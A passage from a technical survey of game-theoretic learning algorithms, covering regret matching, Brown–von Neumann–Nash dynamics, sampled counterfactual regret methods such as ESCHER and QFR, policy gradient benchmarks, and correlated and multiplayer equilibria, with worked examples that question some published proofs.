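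Old scores can also slow regret matching. Ren and colleagues take an example from Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm in which a single player chooses among payoffs of 1, 0 and −1,000,000. In the first round, the player picks at random and gets about −333,333 on average. The two better actions then have almost the same huge regret, and regret matching+ needs 471,407 rounds to settle on the best one. If round *t* is weighted in proportion to *t*, it needs 970 rounds.

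### Playing the average

Cai and colleagues (2025) found a way to turn convergence of the average into convergence of the current strategy. The players run an ordinary low-regret algorithm privately, but in each round they play the average of the strategies that it has produced so far. The algorithm needs the payoffs against the opponent's private strategy, $u_t$, whereas the player sees only the payoffs against the opponent's average, $\bar u_t$. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so the player can recover the former:

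$$u_t = t\,\bar u_t - (t-1)\,\bar u_{t-1}.$$

With optimistic Hedge as the private algorithm, NashConv in round *T* is at most a constant times (log *d*) / *T*, where *d* is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. The bound holds in every round, without choosing *T* in advance. Earlier bounds of order 1/*T* grew with a power of *d*.

The paper states its rates for one-move games, including multiplayer games whose pairwise interactions together form a zero-sum game. The rates also apply to two-player zero-sum trees, because a tree's normal form is a one-move game. Kernelised Hedge can run the private algorithm without listing every plan. The average over plans is the reach-weighted average.

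For neural networks, this doesn't solve the original problem, because the players still have to compute the average strategy. The recovery formula also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.001 in each observed payoff can become an error of about 2 in the recovered payoff after 1,000 rounds. When players see only the payoffs of the actions they take, Cai and colleagues add a procedure for estimating the rest, and the guaranteed rate falls to about *T*^(−1/5).

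### Regret matching without a penalty

The current strategies of ordinary regret matching and regret matching+ can fail to converge even in one-move games. One remedy is to combine regret matching+ with optimism and keep the regret vector from becoming too short. Meng and colleagues proved in 2025 that the current strategies of one such smoothed version converge in one-move games.

The guarantees for Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm's scale-invariant version cover only the average strategy and the best single round, so the current strategy may not converge. With a moving reference, as in Ren and colleagues' method, the current strategy does converge, but the method is not scale-invariant. If we multiply all payoffs by 10, we must also multiply the penalty by 10 to keep its effect the same.

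### Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics

In the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics that Zhang and Stella adapted to game trees, each action's advantage changes its probability directly, without a penalty or a running total.

In a one-move zero-sum game, the proof uses the potential

$$\Gamma = \sum_i \Gamma_i, \qquad \Gamma_i = \tfrac12\sum_a [A_i(a)]_+^2,$$

which is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. It changes for two reasons. When a player's own strategy improves, the remaining advantages shrink. When the opponent's strategy changes, the advantages can grow, but in a zero-sum game these effects cancel when we add up the two players. What remains is

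$$\frac{d\Gamma}{dt} = -2\sum_i S_i\,\Gamma_i, \qquad S_i = \sum_a [A_i(a)]_+.$$

Zhang and Stella write this for one player's potential, but it holds only for the sum. Since $S_i$ is at least $\sqrt{2\Gamma_i}$, Γ is at most 1/*t*² and NashConv is at most 2/*t* in any one-move zero-sum game, from any starting point.

In discrete time, Zhang and Stella use step sizes that shrink like *t*^(−2/3) and derive a bound on Γ that shrinks at the same rate. NashConv is roughly proportional to the square root of Γ, so making the NashConv bound ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many rounds.

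Noise in the payoffs changes the limit. Suppose all actions are equally good, but the player's estimates have normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The positive parts of the errors average 0.4σ, so every action gets a push upwards, which draws the strategy towards uniform play, much like an entropy bonus. Zhang and Stella conclude that Γ eventually stays below ½(*n* − 1)√*n* σ for a player with *n* actions. This can't be right as stated, because multiplying the payoffs and the noise by 10 leaves the limit unchanged, but multiplies Γ by 100 and the bound by only 10. The proof leaves out a factor that depends on the size of the payoffs. The error floor still shrinks to zero as the noise does.

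For game trees, the potential is half the sum of the squared positive counterfactual advantages over all information sets, and Zhang and Stella state that it falls according to the same formula. The formula already fails for a lone player who improves a later choice, and it also fails in zero-sum games when nothing changes at the earlier decision.

For example, suppose Player 1 can stay out, which pays −0.08, or enter and play matching pennies, where Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. Player 1 enters with probability 0.1 and then shows heads with probability 0.1, and Player 2 shows heads with probability 0.55. Entering is also worth −0.08, so Player 1 has no reason to change the first decision. For Player 1, heads has a counterfactual advantage of 0.18. For Player 2, heads has an averaged advantage of 0.72 but a counterfactual advantage of only 0.072, because Player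 1 enters with probability 0.1.

By the formula, the potential should fall at a rate of 0.006, but it rises at a rate of 0.013. The effects of the opponents' changes should cancel, but here they are +0.0210 for Player 1 and −0.0021 for Player 2. They don't cancel because Player 2's counterfactual advantage includes the 10% chance that Player 1 enters, while Player 1's advantage at the coin leaves it out, since counterfactual advantage ignores a player's own reach. Weighting Player 1's term by the probability of entering would make the effects cancel at this moment, but that probability can change over time. The dynamics may still converge despite a temporary rise, but we can't use this potential to prove it.

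The second doubtful step is the assumption that reach probabilities stay above a fixed positive level. The convergence rate on trees requires this assumption, but it fails in the game where Player 1 can stop and win 1, or continue and let Player 2 choose whether Player 1 wins 2 or 0. If Player 1 continues with probability 0.2 and Player 2 picks 0 with probability 0.6, Player 1 prefers to stop. The probability of continuing then falls roughly like 1/*t*, so it stays positive but has no positive lower bound. Play still converges to equilibrium in this game, but not for the reason the proof gives.

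The experiments compare the Brown–von Neumann–Nash method with learning rules that use a moving reference. The one-move tests used tables instead of neural networks, on rock-paper-scissors with one payoff raised to 12 and on a version with a fourth, neutral action. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash method converged faster and more smoothly, although the moving-reference method sometimes reached a lower final NashConv, as expected given the noise floor.

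Zhang and Stella then changed the payoffs during training, abruptly or gradually, moving the large payoff from one matchup to another. Their method adapted quickly each time. The other method's results depended on the temperature and on how often it updated the reference, and no setting worked well in all cases. This is a plausible weakness of moving references, because a reference learned under the old payoffs pulls play in the wrong direction after a change.

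The poker experiments use three neural networks, which supply the strategy, the action values and the opponent's reach probability. The printed algorithm changes each logit by the reach probability times the advantage, divided by the action's probability, and leaves out the step that sets negative advantages to zero. Without that step, the continuous-time version cycles in matching pennies, because the product of $x^2+(1-x)^2$ and $y^2+(1-y)^2$ stays constant, where *x* and *y* are the players' probabilities of heads. If the code matches the printed algorithm, the poker results come from a different learning rule than the one in the theorems.

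### How the methods compare

These methods are all meant to find an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. Their guarantees assume exact payoffs unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Method | Signal | Limit | Type of convergence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving reference with entropy (Perolat and colleagues) | Counterfactual | Nash equilibrium | Last iterate over stages, no rate | Each stage ends exactly at its equilibrium |
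| Falling temperature (*The Power of Regularization*) | Payoffs credited to sequences | Nash equilibrium | About 1/*T*, but only in some rounds | Repeated cuts in temperature |
| Moving reference with regret matching (Ren and colleagues) | Counterfactual | Nash equilibrium | Last iterate, no rate | Each stage ends exactly at its target |
| Optimistic mirror descent (Lee, Kroer and Luo) | Payoffs credited to sequences | Nash equilibrium | Last iterate, sometimes exponentially fast | Small steps; unique equilibrium for entropy |
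| Playing the average of optimistic Hedge (Cai and colleagues) | Payoffs of whole plans | Nash equilibrium | Last iterate, log *d* / *T* in every round | Players must compute the average |
| Smoothed optimistic regret matching+ (Meng and colleagues) | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium | Last iterate | Proved for one-move games only |
| Scale-invariant regret matching (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm) | Counterfactual | Nash equilibrium | Average and best iterate | The 1/*T* rate for the average needs an equilibrium that reaches all of a player's own decisions |
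| Brown–von Neumann–Nash, one move | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium; near it with noise | Last iterate, 2/*t* in continuous time | One-move games |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash with reach weights (Zhang and Stella) | Counterfactual | Nash equilibrium in the experiments, approximately | Not proved | The tree proof has two faulty steps |

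## Learning from sampled play: can the counterfactual weight be dropped?

Most of the guarantees in that table assume that players know the exact payoff of every action. In a large game they have to learn from hands they play against each other, and ordinary hands give them an estimate of the trajectory signal. Converting that estimate into the counterfactual signal means dividing by the player's own reach probability, which can be tiny. Some researchers have found ways to keep the counterfactual weight without the division, and others have tried to prove that learners don't need the weight.

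### Why the estimates explode

The basic sampled version of CFR, outcome sampling, plays one hand per update. The learning player follows a sampling strategy $\tilde\pi_i$, which may differ from the current strategy $\pi_i$, and everyone else plays as usual. For an information set *I* that the hand passes through, McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *ESCHER*, write the estimated counterfactual value as

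$$\hat v_i(I) = \frac{1}{\rho^{\tilde\pi_i}(I)}\times\frac{\rho^{\pi_i}(I\to z)}{\rho^{\tilde\pi_i}(I\to z)}\times u_i(z).$$

Here *z* is the final node of the hand, $u_i(z)$ is the payoff there, and $\rho(I\to z)$ is the probability of the player's own choices between *I* and *z*. The first factor corrects for how rarely the sampling strategy reaches *I*, and the second for the difference between the two strategies after *I*.

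Suppose the player has five actions at every decision and samples them uniformly. The player's own choices then lead to any particular tenth decision about once in two million hands, so the first factor turns a win of 1 into a win of about two million. A neural network learns by reducing squared errors, so a few enormous targets dominate its training and disturb its predictions at other information sets.

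### Keeping the weight without the division

McAleer and colleagues' algorithm, ESCHER, removes both factors. It removes the first by sampling the learning player's actions from a fixed strategy, such as uniform play. It removes the second by using a trained network's estimates of node values in place of the hand's payoff, where a node includes the players' hidden cards. At each node *h* that the hand visits, ESCHER adds $Q_i^\pi(h,a) - V_i^\pi(h)$ to the regret of every action *a*.

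In the earlier example, the others reach the two nodes of a set with probabilities 0.02 and 0.08. Action *a* is worth 5 at the first node and −1 at the second, and *b* is worth 0 at both. When the two actions are equally likely, the regret of *a* is 2.5 at the first node and −0.5 at the second. If the fixed sampling strategy leads to this set a quarter of the time, the average amount added per hand is 0.25 × (0.02 × 2.5 − 0.08 × 0.5) = 0.0025, a quarter of the counterfactual advantage of 0.01. No single entry is larger than 2.5.

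The opponents' part of the weight comes from how often hands reach each node. The player's own part is 0.25 in every round and for every action, and constant factors don't affect regret matching. This method would fail if the player sampled from the current strategy, because the player's part would change from round to round.

McAleer and colleagues prove that if the node values are exact, each player's total regret grows no faster than √*T* with high probability, so the average strategies approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The bound is inversely proportional to the smallest probability that the sampling strategy reaches any information set. In the game with five actions per decision, this multiplies the bound by about two million at the tenth decision, so the large factor that was in the individual estimates is now in the bound.

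(They also give a bound for imperfect node values, in which the errors add a fixed amount to total regret. An error that persists adds to the regret in every round, so the amount should grow with *T*. Average regret would then level off at a value proportional to the error.)

The table gives the variance of the estimated regrets in three board games where players can't see each other's moves. DREAM, the earlier sampled method, keeps the importance weight and uses learned values only as a baseline.

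| Game | ESCHER | ESCHER with DREAM's baseline | ESCHER with the importance weight | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.26 | 41 | 14 million | 46 million |
| Dark Hex, 4×4 | 0.18 | 130 | 310 million | 280 million |
| Dark Hex, 5×5 | 0.13 | 330 | 200,000 | 530 million |

Part of the gap arises because ESCHER estimates a smaller quantity, but the absolute size is still what matters for a network that has to fit the numbers. In dark chess, ESCHER won over 90% of its games against DREAM and neural fictitious self-play, although both played no better than random there. ESCHER still needs a second network to imitate the average strategy.

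Two other methods avoid the division. The advantage regret-matching actor-critic (ARMAC), which Audrūnas Gruslys and colleagues introduced in 2020, stores past strategies and replays them to estimate the advantages they produced. Actor-critic Hedge trains a network to approximate regrets and converts them into probabilities with Hedge. In *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in a Large-Scale Imperfect-Information Game* (2022), Fu and colleagues derive this method from a weighted form of CFR and prove that the weighted form converges to Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. Their program beat a human champion at two-player Mahjong.

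According to Liu and colleagues, the guarantees for ARMAC and actor-critic Hedge assume infinitely many samples and do not cover the current strategies.

### One proof for three signals

Liu and colleagues' own algorithm, Q-function based regret minimisation (QFR), directly uses the signal from sampled hands. Their analysis covers all three signals through the multiplier that converts each one into the counterfactual value. The table lists this multiplier, *m*, and the weight the algorithm gives its penalty at each information set. In the table, τ is the temperature.

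| Signal | Multiplier *m* | Weight of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 1 | $\tau\,\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)$ |
| Averaged | $\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)$ | $\tau$ |
| Trajectory | $1/\rho^{\pi_i}(I)$ | $\tau\,\rho^{\pi_i}(I)\,\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)$ |

The proof's two conditions, that the multiplier stays bounded and changes slowly, are

$$0 < M_1 \le m_t(I) \le M_2, \qquad |m_{t+1}(I) - m_t(I)| \le C\,\eta_{\text{above}}(I).$$

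Here $\eta_{\text{above}}(I)$ is the largest step size at any decision, by either player, on the way to *I*. (A similar condition limits the change in *m* as a proportion of its size.)

Forced exploration gives the bounds, and small steps at earlier decisions limit the changes, because *m* depends only on the strategies there.

The second condition matters because of what is left over when one adds up the progress at an information set. Let $D_t$ be the divergence between the equilibrium strategy at *I* and the current one. With a constant multiplier, most terms cancel between one round and the next. With a changing multiplier, the sum contains

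$$\sum_t\Big(\frac{m_t - m_{t-1}}{\eta} - \tau\,\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)\Big)\,D_t,$$

where η is the step size at *I*. The first term in the brackets is the error from reweighting old rounds, and the second is the pull of the penalty towards equilibrium. The proof works if the pull is stronger, and since *m* changes by at most $C\,\eta_{\text{above}}$ per round, this requires $\eta_{\text{above}}/\eta$ to be at most a constant times τ. This is why decisions near the top of the tree must learn more slowly than those below them.

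Suppose that *C* is 1, the temperature is 0.1, and the others always reach *I* with probability at least 0.05. The pull is then at least 0.005, so the step size one level above *I* must be less than 1/200 of the step size at *I*, and two levels above, less than 1/40,000. In the example with odd and even rounds, which had no such limit, the averaged signal's multiplier jumped between 0.5 and 0.01 every round, however small the learner's own steps were.

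The penalty also needs a weight that can be estimated from sampled hands. The usual dilated penalty weights each information set by the player's own reach probability. Sampled hands reach the set with that probability times everyone else's, so estimating this penalty would again require dividing by the others' part. Liu and colleagues instead weight the penalty by everyone's reach probability and call it bidilated. Each hand that reaches a set then contributes that set's penalty once, with no correction. Each player's penalty is added to the other's payoff, so the game stays zero-sum. With entropy, this is Perolat and colleagues' zero-sum charge without a reference strategy.

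The sampled algorithm uses the trajectory signal. After each hand, it goes back through the information sets that the hand visited and estimates a value for each action. For the action the player took, it adds τ times the entropy of the player's later choices to the final payoff, subtracts τ times the entropy of the opponent's later choices, and divides the result by the action's probability. The other actions get an estimate of zero. It then takes two mirror descent steps with these estimates, one to update the strategy and one to anticipate the next round, as in other optimistic rules. Strategies at unvisited sets stay the same.

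### What the theorem gives

With step sizes proportional to 1/√*T* and the required ratios between levels, Liu and colleagues prove that after *T* hands, with high probability,

$$\min_{t\le T} D(\pi^*,\pi_t) \le \frac{C'}{\sqrt T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here π* is the equilibrium of the game with the penalty and forced exploration, and *D* is the reach-weighted divergence used throughout the convergence proofs. They prove the same rate for all three signals when the players know exact values, and for the trajectory signal when they learn from single hands. Earlier guarantees for sampled play covered only average strategies or relied on importance weights.

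The guarantee covers only the best strategy so far. The target is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, but its exploitability there is at most proportional to τ. The theorem doesn't cover how to lower τ during learning, for which Liu and colleagues refer to an existing annealing technique. *D* behaves like a squared distance, so the guaranteed error in the probabilities shrinks only like *T*^(−1/4), and making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many hands.

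The constant can be very large because the proof divides by the temperature τ, by the opponent's smallest contribution to the probability of reaching any information set, and by chance's contribution. In Kuhn poker with a temperature of 0.1 and a minimum probability of 0.05 for every action, these divisors alone multiply the bound by about 1,200. After *k* moves by the opponent, the opponent's contribution can be as small as 0.05^*k*. As with ESCHER, the update no longer uses the reach probabilities, but they still affect the guarantee.

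### Tests on four small games

Liu and colleagues compared QFR with five other sampled methods in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, four-sided Liar's Dice and 2×2 Abrupt Dark Hex, a hidden-move version of Hex, running each method 100 times per game. QFR beat sampled CFR, sampled CFR+, magnetic mirror descent and balanced mirror descent in all four games. It also beat balanced FTRL everywhere except in Liar's Dice, where QFR reached a NashConv of 0.174 and balanced FTRL 0.167. Liu and colleagues suggest that Liar's Dice may be too easy a game to show differences between the methods, since exact updates solve it within 50 iterations.

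The experiments used the same step size at every information set, contrary to the theorem's requirement. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that QFR is easier to use than the theory implies. But the theorem therefore doesn't explain the results, because the condition that keeps the multiplier stable may not have held.

The comparison with CFR doesn't isolate the effect of the signal either, because CFR and CFR+ used importance-weighted counterfactual estimates but also lacked QFR's penalty and optimistic step. Magnetic mirror descent used the same trajectory estimates as QFR and still did worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to QFR's optimistic step. They tuned step size, temperature, exploration and type of penalty for QFR and magnetic mirror descent, but only step size for the two balanced methods.

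### A guarantee for the current strategy

Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, gave a guarantee for the last strategy instead of the best one. They describe the number of rounds in Liu and colleagues' theorem as only pseudo-polynomial in the size of the game. Their own bounds on iterations and sampled hands are polynomial in the required accuracy and in several measures of the game's size.

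The main obstacle is that a player following the trajectory signal can get stuck, like the lone player who learned to stop for 4 when continuing could have led to 10. If that player starts from the same strategy but must continue at least 5% of the time, the later decision keeps receiving updates. The probability of taking the 10 then passes 40% within 3.6 units of time, and from then on continuing is worth more than 4.

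Kalogiannis and Farina prove a general version of this. A player's payoff is linear in the sequence weights, although it is a complicated function of the separate choices at each information set. If exploration keeps every information set reachable, the gain from the best change to the whole strategy is at most a constant times the gain indicated by the separate choices, so no change to the strategy helps a player who can't improve any single choice.

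Giving every action a minimum probability wouldn't keep that constant moderate. With a minimum of 0.05, the player's own part of the reach probability could be as low as 10⁻¹³ after ten moves. Kalogiannis and Farina therefore have each player, with a small probability γ, pick one of their information sets at random before the game. The player then makes all the moves that lead towards that set and plays normally afterwards. Each of a player's *N* sets then has an own reach probability of at least γ/*N*. With γ = 0.05 and a million sets, this minimum is 5 × 10⁻⁸.

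They add Liu and colleagues' bidilated penalty, update the players in turn, and let one learn much faster than the other, whereas standard self-play trains both at the same speed. The fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect optimises against an opponent who has already adapted. The current strategies then converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium without importance weights.

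One of their three algorithms, natural policy gradient, bears directly on the averaged signal. It rescales the ordinary policy gradient by a matrix that records how often play visits each information set and takes each action. This cancels both reach factors, and the update becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid I)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\mid I)^{1-\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta\,Q_\tau(I,a)},$$

followed by a projection that keeps every action's probability above the minimum. $Q_\tau$ is the averaged action value with the penalties included. So the scores decay and the learner adds plain averaged values, with no counterfactual weight, and the current strategy provably converges.

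The bounds contain a factor of 2^*D*, where *D* is the height of the tree. Kalogiannis and Farina say that this factor is polynomial in the size of the game, because the height grows only with the logarithm of the size. That is true of trees that branch evenly, but in a game where players take turns to stop or continue, the height is proportional to the number of nodes, so the factor is exponential in the size of the game.

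They tested three versions of the natural policy gradient algorithm in the same four kinds of game that Liu and colleagues used. Exploitability fell over time, and the results compared well with those of CFR and magnetic mirror descent.

### Seven thousand training runs

These theorems are for strategies stored in tables or in networks without approximation error. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested neural networks in much larger games. Their hypothesis was that ordinary policy gradient methods, properly tuned, do at least as well as methods built on fictitious play, CFR or double oracle. (Double oracle repeatedly adds best responses to a pool of strategies and finds an equilibrium among the pool.)

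Such comparisons had been hard to interpret. In small games like Leduc poker, a network mainly has to learn precise probabilities for situations it sees repeatedly. In large games, researchers relied on matches between programs, where A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that computes exact exploitability for five larger games in about 30 to 90 seconds.

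| Game | Nodes | Information sets | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

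In the four board games, neither player sees the other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell has to choose another one, except in the abrupt versions, where the player loses the turn.

They compared seven algorithms. Three were generic policy gradient methods: PPO, phasic policy gradient (a variant of PPO) and magnetic mirror descent. The others were neural fictitious self-play, the double-oracle method PSRO, ESCHER, and regularised Nash dynamics, the method behind DeepNash. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each. Every run trained for 10 million steps. The 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs took more than 345,000 CPU hours in total.

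None of the other four algorithms outperformed the generic methods, which performed about equally well. Neural fictitious self-play and regularised Nash dynamics matched or approached them in some games but usually did worse. PSRO sometimes found an exact equilibrium in 3×3 Dark Hex, where the first player can force a win without randomising, but it did poorly in most other cases. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking.

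The best methods in these tests used policy gradient updates, which multiply an action's averaged advantage by the probability that play visits the information set and by the probability of the action. They therefore didn't use the counterfactual weight, and they kept the action's probability, the factor that Hennes and colleagues removed to get NeuRD. Regularised Nash dynamics, which uses NeuRD, did no better. So in games of this size, within 10 million steps, a learner can match the alternatives without the counterfactual weight.

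The results don't show that the weight is harmful, because no run changed only the learning signal. Of the seven algorithms, only ESCHER was built to accumulate counterfactual regrets, but it also differs from PPO in its use of regret matching, learned node values, an averaging network and uniform sampling. Rudolph and colleagues point to the sampling as a weakness, because a player who moves at random rarely reaches the positions that matter.

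They also don't show that plain policy gradient converges. All three generic methods took their default entropy bonus from Sokota and colleagues' work on magnetic mirror descent, which used more entropy than is usual for problems with one learner. With a strong bonus and limited step sizes, PPO resembles the regularised rules that the theorems cover, but it lacks the theorems' forced exploration and different learning speeds.

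Rudolph and colleagues state that they have not established their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only one or a few algorithms from each family, and all the algorithms still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps. The methods that lost may do better with other settings. Samuel Sokota, one of the researchers, also led the work on magnetic mirror descent, and the team published all its tuning results so that others can check for bias.

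### Reach weights during play

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) directly compares two reach weights in programs that continue learning during a game. Each program starts from a trained strategy, called the blueprint, and improves it with regularised Nash dynamics from the current position onwards. It has to decide how likely each hidden state is.

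The simpler method, called Bayesian, gives each state its full reach probability, assuming that both players have followed the blueprint so far. This can go wrong even if the blueprint is perfect. As in rock-paper-scissors with announced strategies, every reply to a fixed equilibrium strategy can earn the same amount, so the program may settle on a reply that is easy to exploit.

The safer method, the resolving gadget, leaves out the opponent's part of the reach probability, so each hidden state is weighted as it is in the opponent's counterfactual values. The opponent can also take a fixed payoff instead of entering the position. If the program solves this altered game exactly and the fixed payoffs are the opponent's best-response values, the result can't be more exploitable than the blueprint. But ordinary hands reach states with their full probability, so the program has to divide by the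 opponent's reach probability when it learns which states to sample. This brings back the importance weight, although it now affects the model of hidden states instead of the strategy's updates.

In small versions of Goofspiel, Leduc poker and Battleship, where Kubicek and colleagues could compute exploitability, the resolving gadget improved weak blueprints more than the Bayesian method did. With the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc poker, the gadget made play slightly more exploitable, probably because of noise and limited time. In larger games they could only play matches against the blueprint, and the Bayesian method often scored higher. They suggest that the resolving gadget learns more slowly because it scales each update by the probability that the opponent enters the position. But a strategy can beat one fixed opponent and still be easy to exploit, so the results in large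 games don't show that the counterfactual weight is unnecessary for safe play.

The choice of solver also matters when few real games can be played. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) trains players partly on games generated by a neural network. Holeček and Lisý rejected the simplest policy gradient estimator because it was too sensitive to tuning. They preferred regularised Nash dynamics to magnetic mirror descent, partly because its guarantee is for an exact Nash equilibrium. But they also say, citing Rudolph and colleagues, that well-tuned policy gradient methods reach excellent strategies when simulated games are plentiful.

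## More than two players and general payoffs

The results so far depend on the players' payoffs cancelling when we add up their regrets in a two-player zero-sum game. With three players, or with payoffs that don't sum to zero, they generally don't cancel. We can still run the learning rules, but most of the guarantees no longer hold.

### What low regret is still worth

As in one-move games, low regret guarantees only that the long-run frequencies of joint play approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, where no player would gain by committing in advance to one action. Such an equilibrium can be far from a Nash equilibrium.

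Suppose two friends each pick one of two cafés, and each gets 1 if they meet. Each can take a free bus or a taxi that costs 0.4. They always take taxis, and they meet at café A in odd rounds and café B in even rounds, so each earns 0.6 per round. Always taking the bus to the same café would have earned only 0.5, so neither has any regret, although the taxi is worse than the bus whatever the other friend does. Under their average strategies, each picks a café at random and takes a taxi, which earns 0.1. Either could earn 0.5 by switching to the bus, so NashConv is 0.8.

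Learners who accumulate scores would not end up there. The bus's score rises by 0.4 more than the taxi's in every round, so Hedge soon almost never chooses the taxi. Gibson's *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) proved that regret minimisation of the kind CFR uses eliminates iteratively dominated strategies, which are those that become worse than some alternative once other dominated strategies are gone. Low regret alone doesn't guarantee this, as the example of the friends shows.

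A correlated equilibrium is stricter. A mediator draws a combination of actions and tells each player only their own part, and nobody gains by disobeying. But the players' average strategies still need not form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. If both go, each gets 0. If one goes, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both wait, each gets 3. A traffic light that picks one driver at random is a correlated equilibrium, since a driver told to go prefers 4 to 3 and a driver told to wait prefers 2 to 0. If each driver instead goes half the time independently, waiting earns 2.5 and going earns 2, so this is not a Nash equilibrium.

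To reach correlated equilibria, players need low swap regret, which measures how much they would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* (Piliouras, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) proves that the replicator dynamics achieve this without modification in almost all games with two players and two actions each. The result also covers a stronger kind of regret, which some other low-regret rules fail to keep low in games of the same size. For larger games, the paper has only experiments.

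### Correlated play on a tree

Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges extended correlated equilibrium to extensive-form games in 2008. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws a complete plan for each player before the game but reveals each recommended action only when the player reaches that information set. A player who ignores a recommendation receives no more. The mediator's distribution over plans is an equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring a recommendation. In the coarse version, players must decide at each information set whether to obey before they hear the recommendation.

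If the two friends choose a café first and a means of transport afterwards, always meeting by taxi is still a coarse correlated equilibrium of the table of whole plans. But a friend who has already followed the advice to go to café A knows that the other is going there too, and can gain 0.4 by choosing the bus, with or without hearing the next recommendation. The distribution therefore satisfies neither tree version of the equilibrium.

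Celli, Marchesi and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, found uncoupled learning rules that lead to extensive-form correlated equilibria. *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2021) presents the result for any number of players and any payoffs, under perfect recall. The rules keep each player's trigger regret low. Trigger regret is what the player would have gained if, every time their plan called for a particular action at a particular information set, they had switched to the best fixed continuation from there. As in CFR, minimizing this regret splits into a local problem at each decision point.

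At the usual rate of 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds. *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022) gives rules that reach a rate of *T*^(−3/4) if all players use them, which reduces the factor to about 22. Each round also requires finding a strategy that the suggested switches leave unchanged. For extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium, a direct formula gives this strategy and avoids a computationally heavy step.

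These results are about the frequencies of joint play, which a player can't reproduce alone when playing with someone new. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, illustrate this with a game in which two players each get 1 if they pick the same letter and 0 otherwise. One player has learned in self-play to pick *a*, and the other has learned in a separate run to pick *b*. Each strategy was optimal in training, but the players earn nothing when they play together.

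### Zero-sum games made of pairs

The averages do reach Nash equilibrium in zero-sum polymatrix games, where payoffs add up over pairs of players. The proof is nearly the same as for two players. A fixed strategy's total payoff against the past depends only on each opponent's own average, because no term involves two opponents at once. The players' payoffs sum to zero both in every past round and for the averages. Adding up the regrets therefore gives

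$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\bar\pi) \le \frac1T\sum_i R_i(T).$$

In other three-player games, a strategy's past payoff can depend on how often two opponents played particular actions at the same time, which their separate averages don't show.

For results about the current strategy, the useful class is monotone games, which is wider. In these games, Perolat and colleagues' reach-divided penalty leads the current strategy to a regularised equilibrium. *Slingshot Perturbation to Learning in Monotone Games* (2023) proves that the current strategy converges to an exact Nash equilibrium at known rates, with exact or noisy payoffs. Its method updates the reference strategy at regular intervals, as the staged scheme does, and allows many penalties besides the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

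With three players, even a Nash equilibrium strategy doesn't protect a player as it would in a two-player zero-sum game. In an example from MacQueen and Wright, Player 0 can relax or defend, and Players 1 and 2 can attack Player 0 or each other. An attack takes β from its target if the target is a relaxed Player 0 or a player who is attacking Player 0. It is an equilibrium for Player 0 to relax while the other two attack each other, and everyone gets 0. If only one attacker switches to Player 0, they gain nothing, because the other attacker then wins β from them. But if both switch, Player 0 loses 2β.

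### Counterfactual regret minimisation with three or more players

CFR often performs well in multiplayer games even without a guarantee. Gibson reports that it produced winning three-player Texas hold'em programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program, also based on self-play, beat professionals at multiplayer no-limit hold'em.

The evidence on how close play gets to equilibrium is less consistent. Lanctot's runs on three- and four-player Kuhn poker came close. In three-player Leduc poker, Abou Risk and Szafron reported in 2010 that a player could still gain 0.130 by deviating after 10⁸ iterations of CFR. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) cites their work as showing that CFR converges in three-player Kuhn poker but not in Leduc.

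MacQueen and Wright got a much better result. They ran CFR 30 times on three-player Leduc poker with eight cards, for 10,000 iterations each, and no player could gain more than 0.017 by deviating in any run. With CFR+, the gain was at most 0.013 after 1,000 iterations.

Their explanation is that learned strategies stay in a part of the game that is almost a zero-sum polymatrix game. A small example called Bad Card doesn't split into pairs as a whole, but it does once the players stop making dominated folds. For Leduc poker, they trained 900 strategy profiles with CFR+ and fitted a polymatrix game to the payoffs from matches between players from different runs. The average error of the fit was 0.009 per player (taking the worst case in each batch), and each pair of strategies was within about 0.004 of equilibrium in its two-player part.

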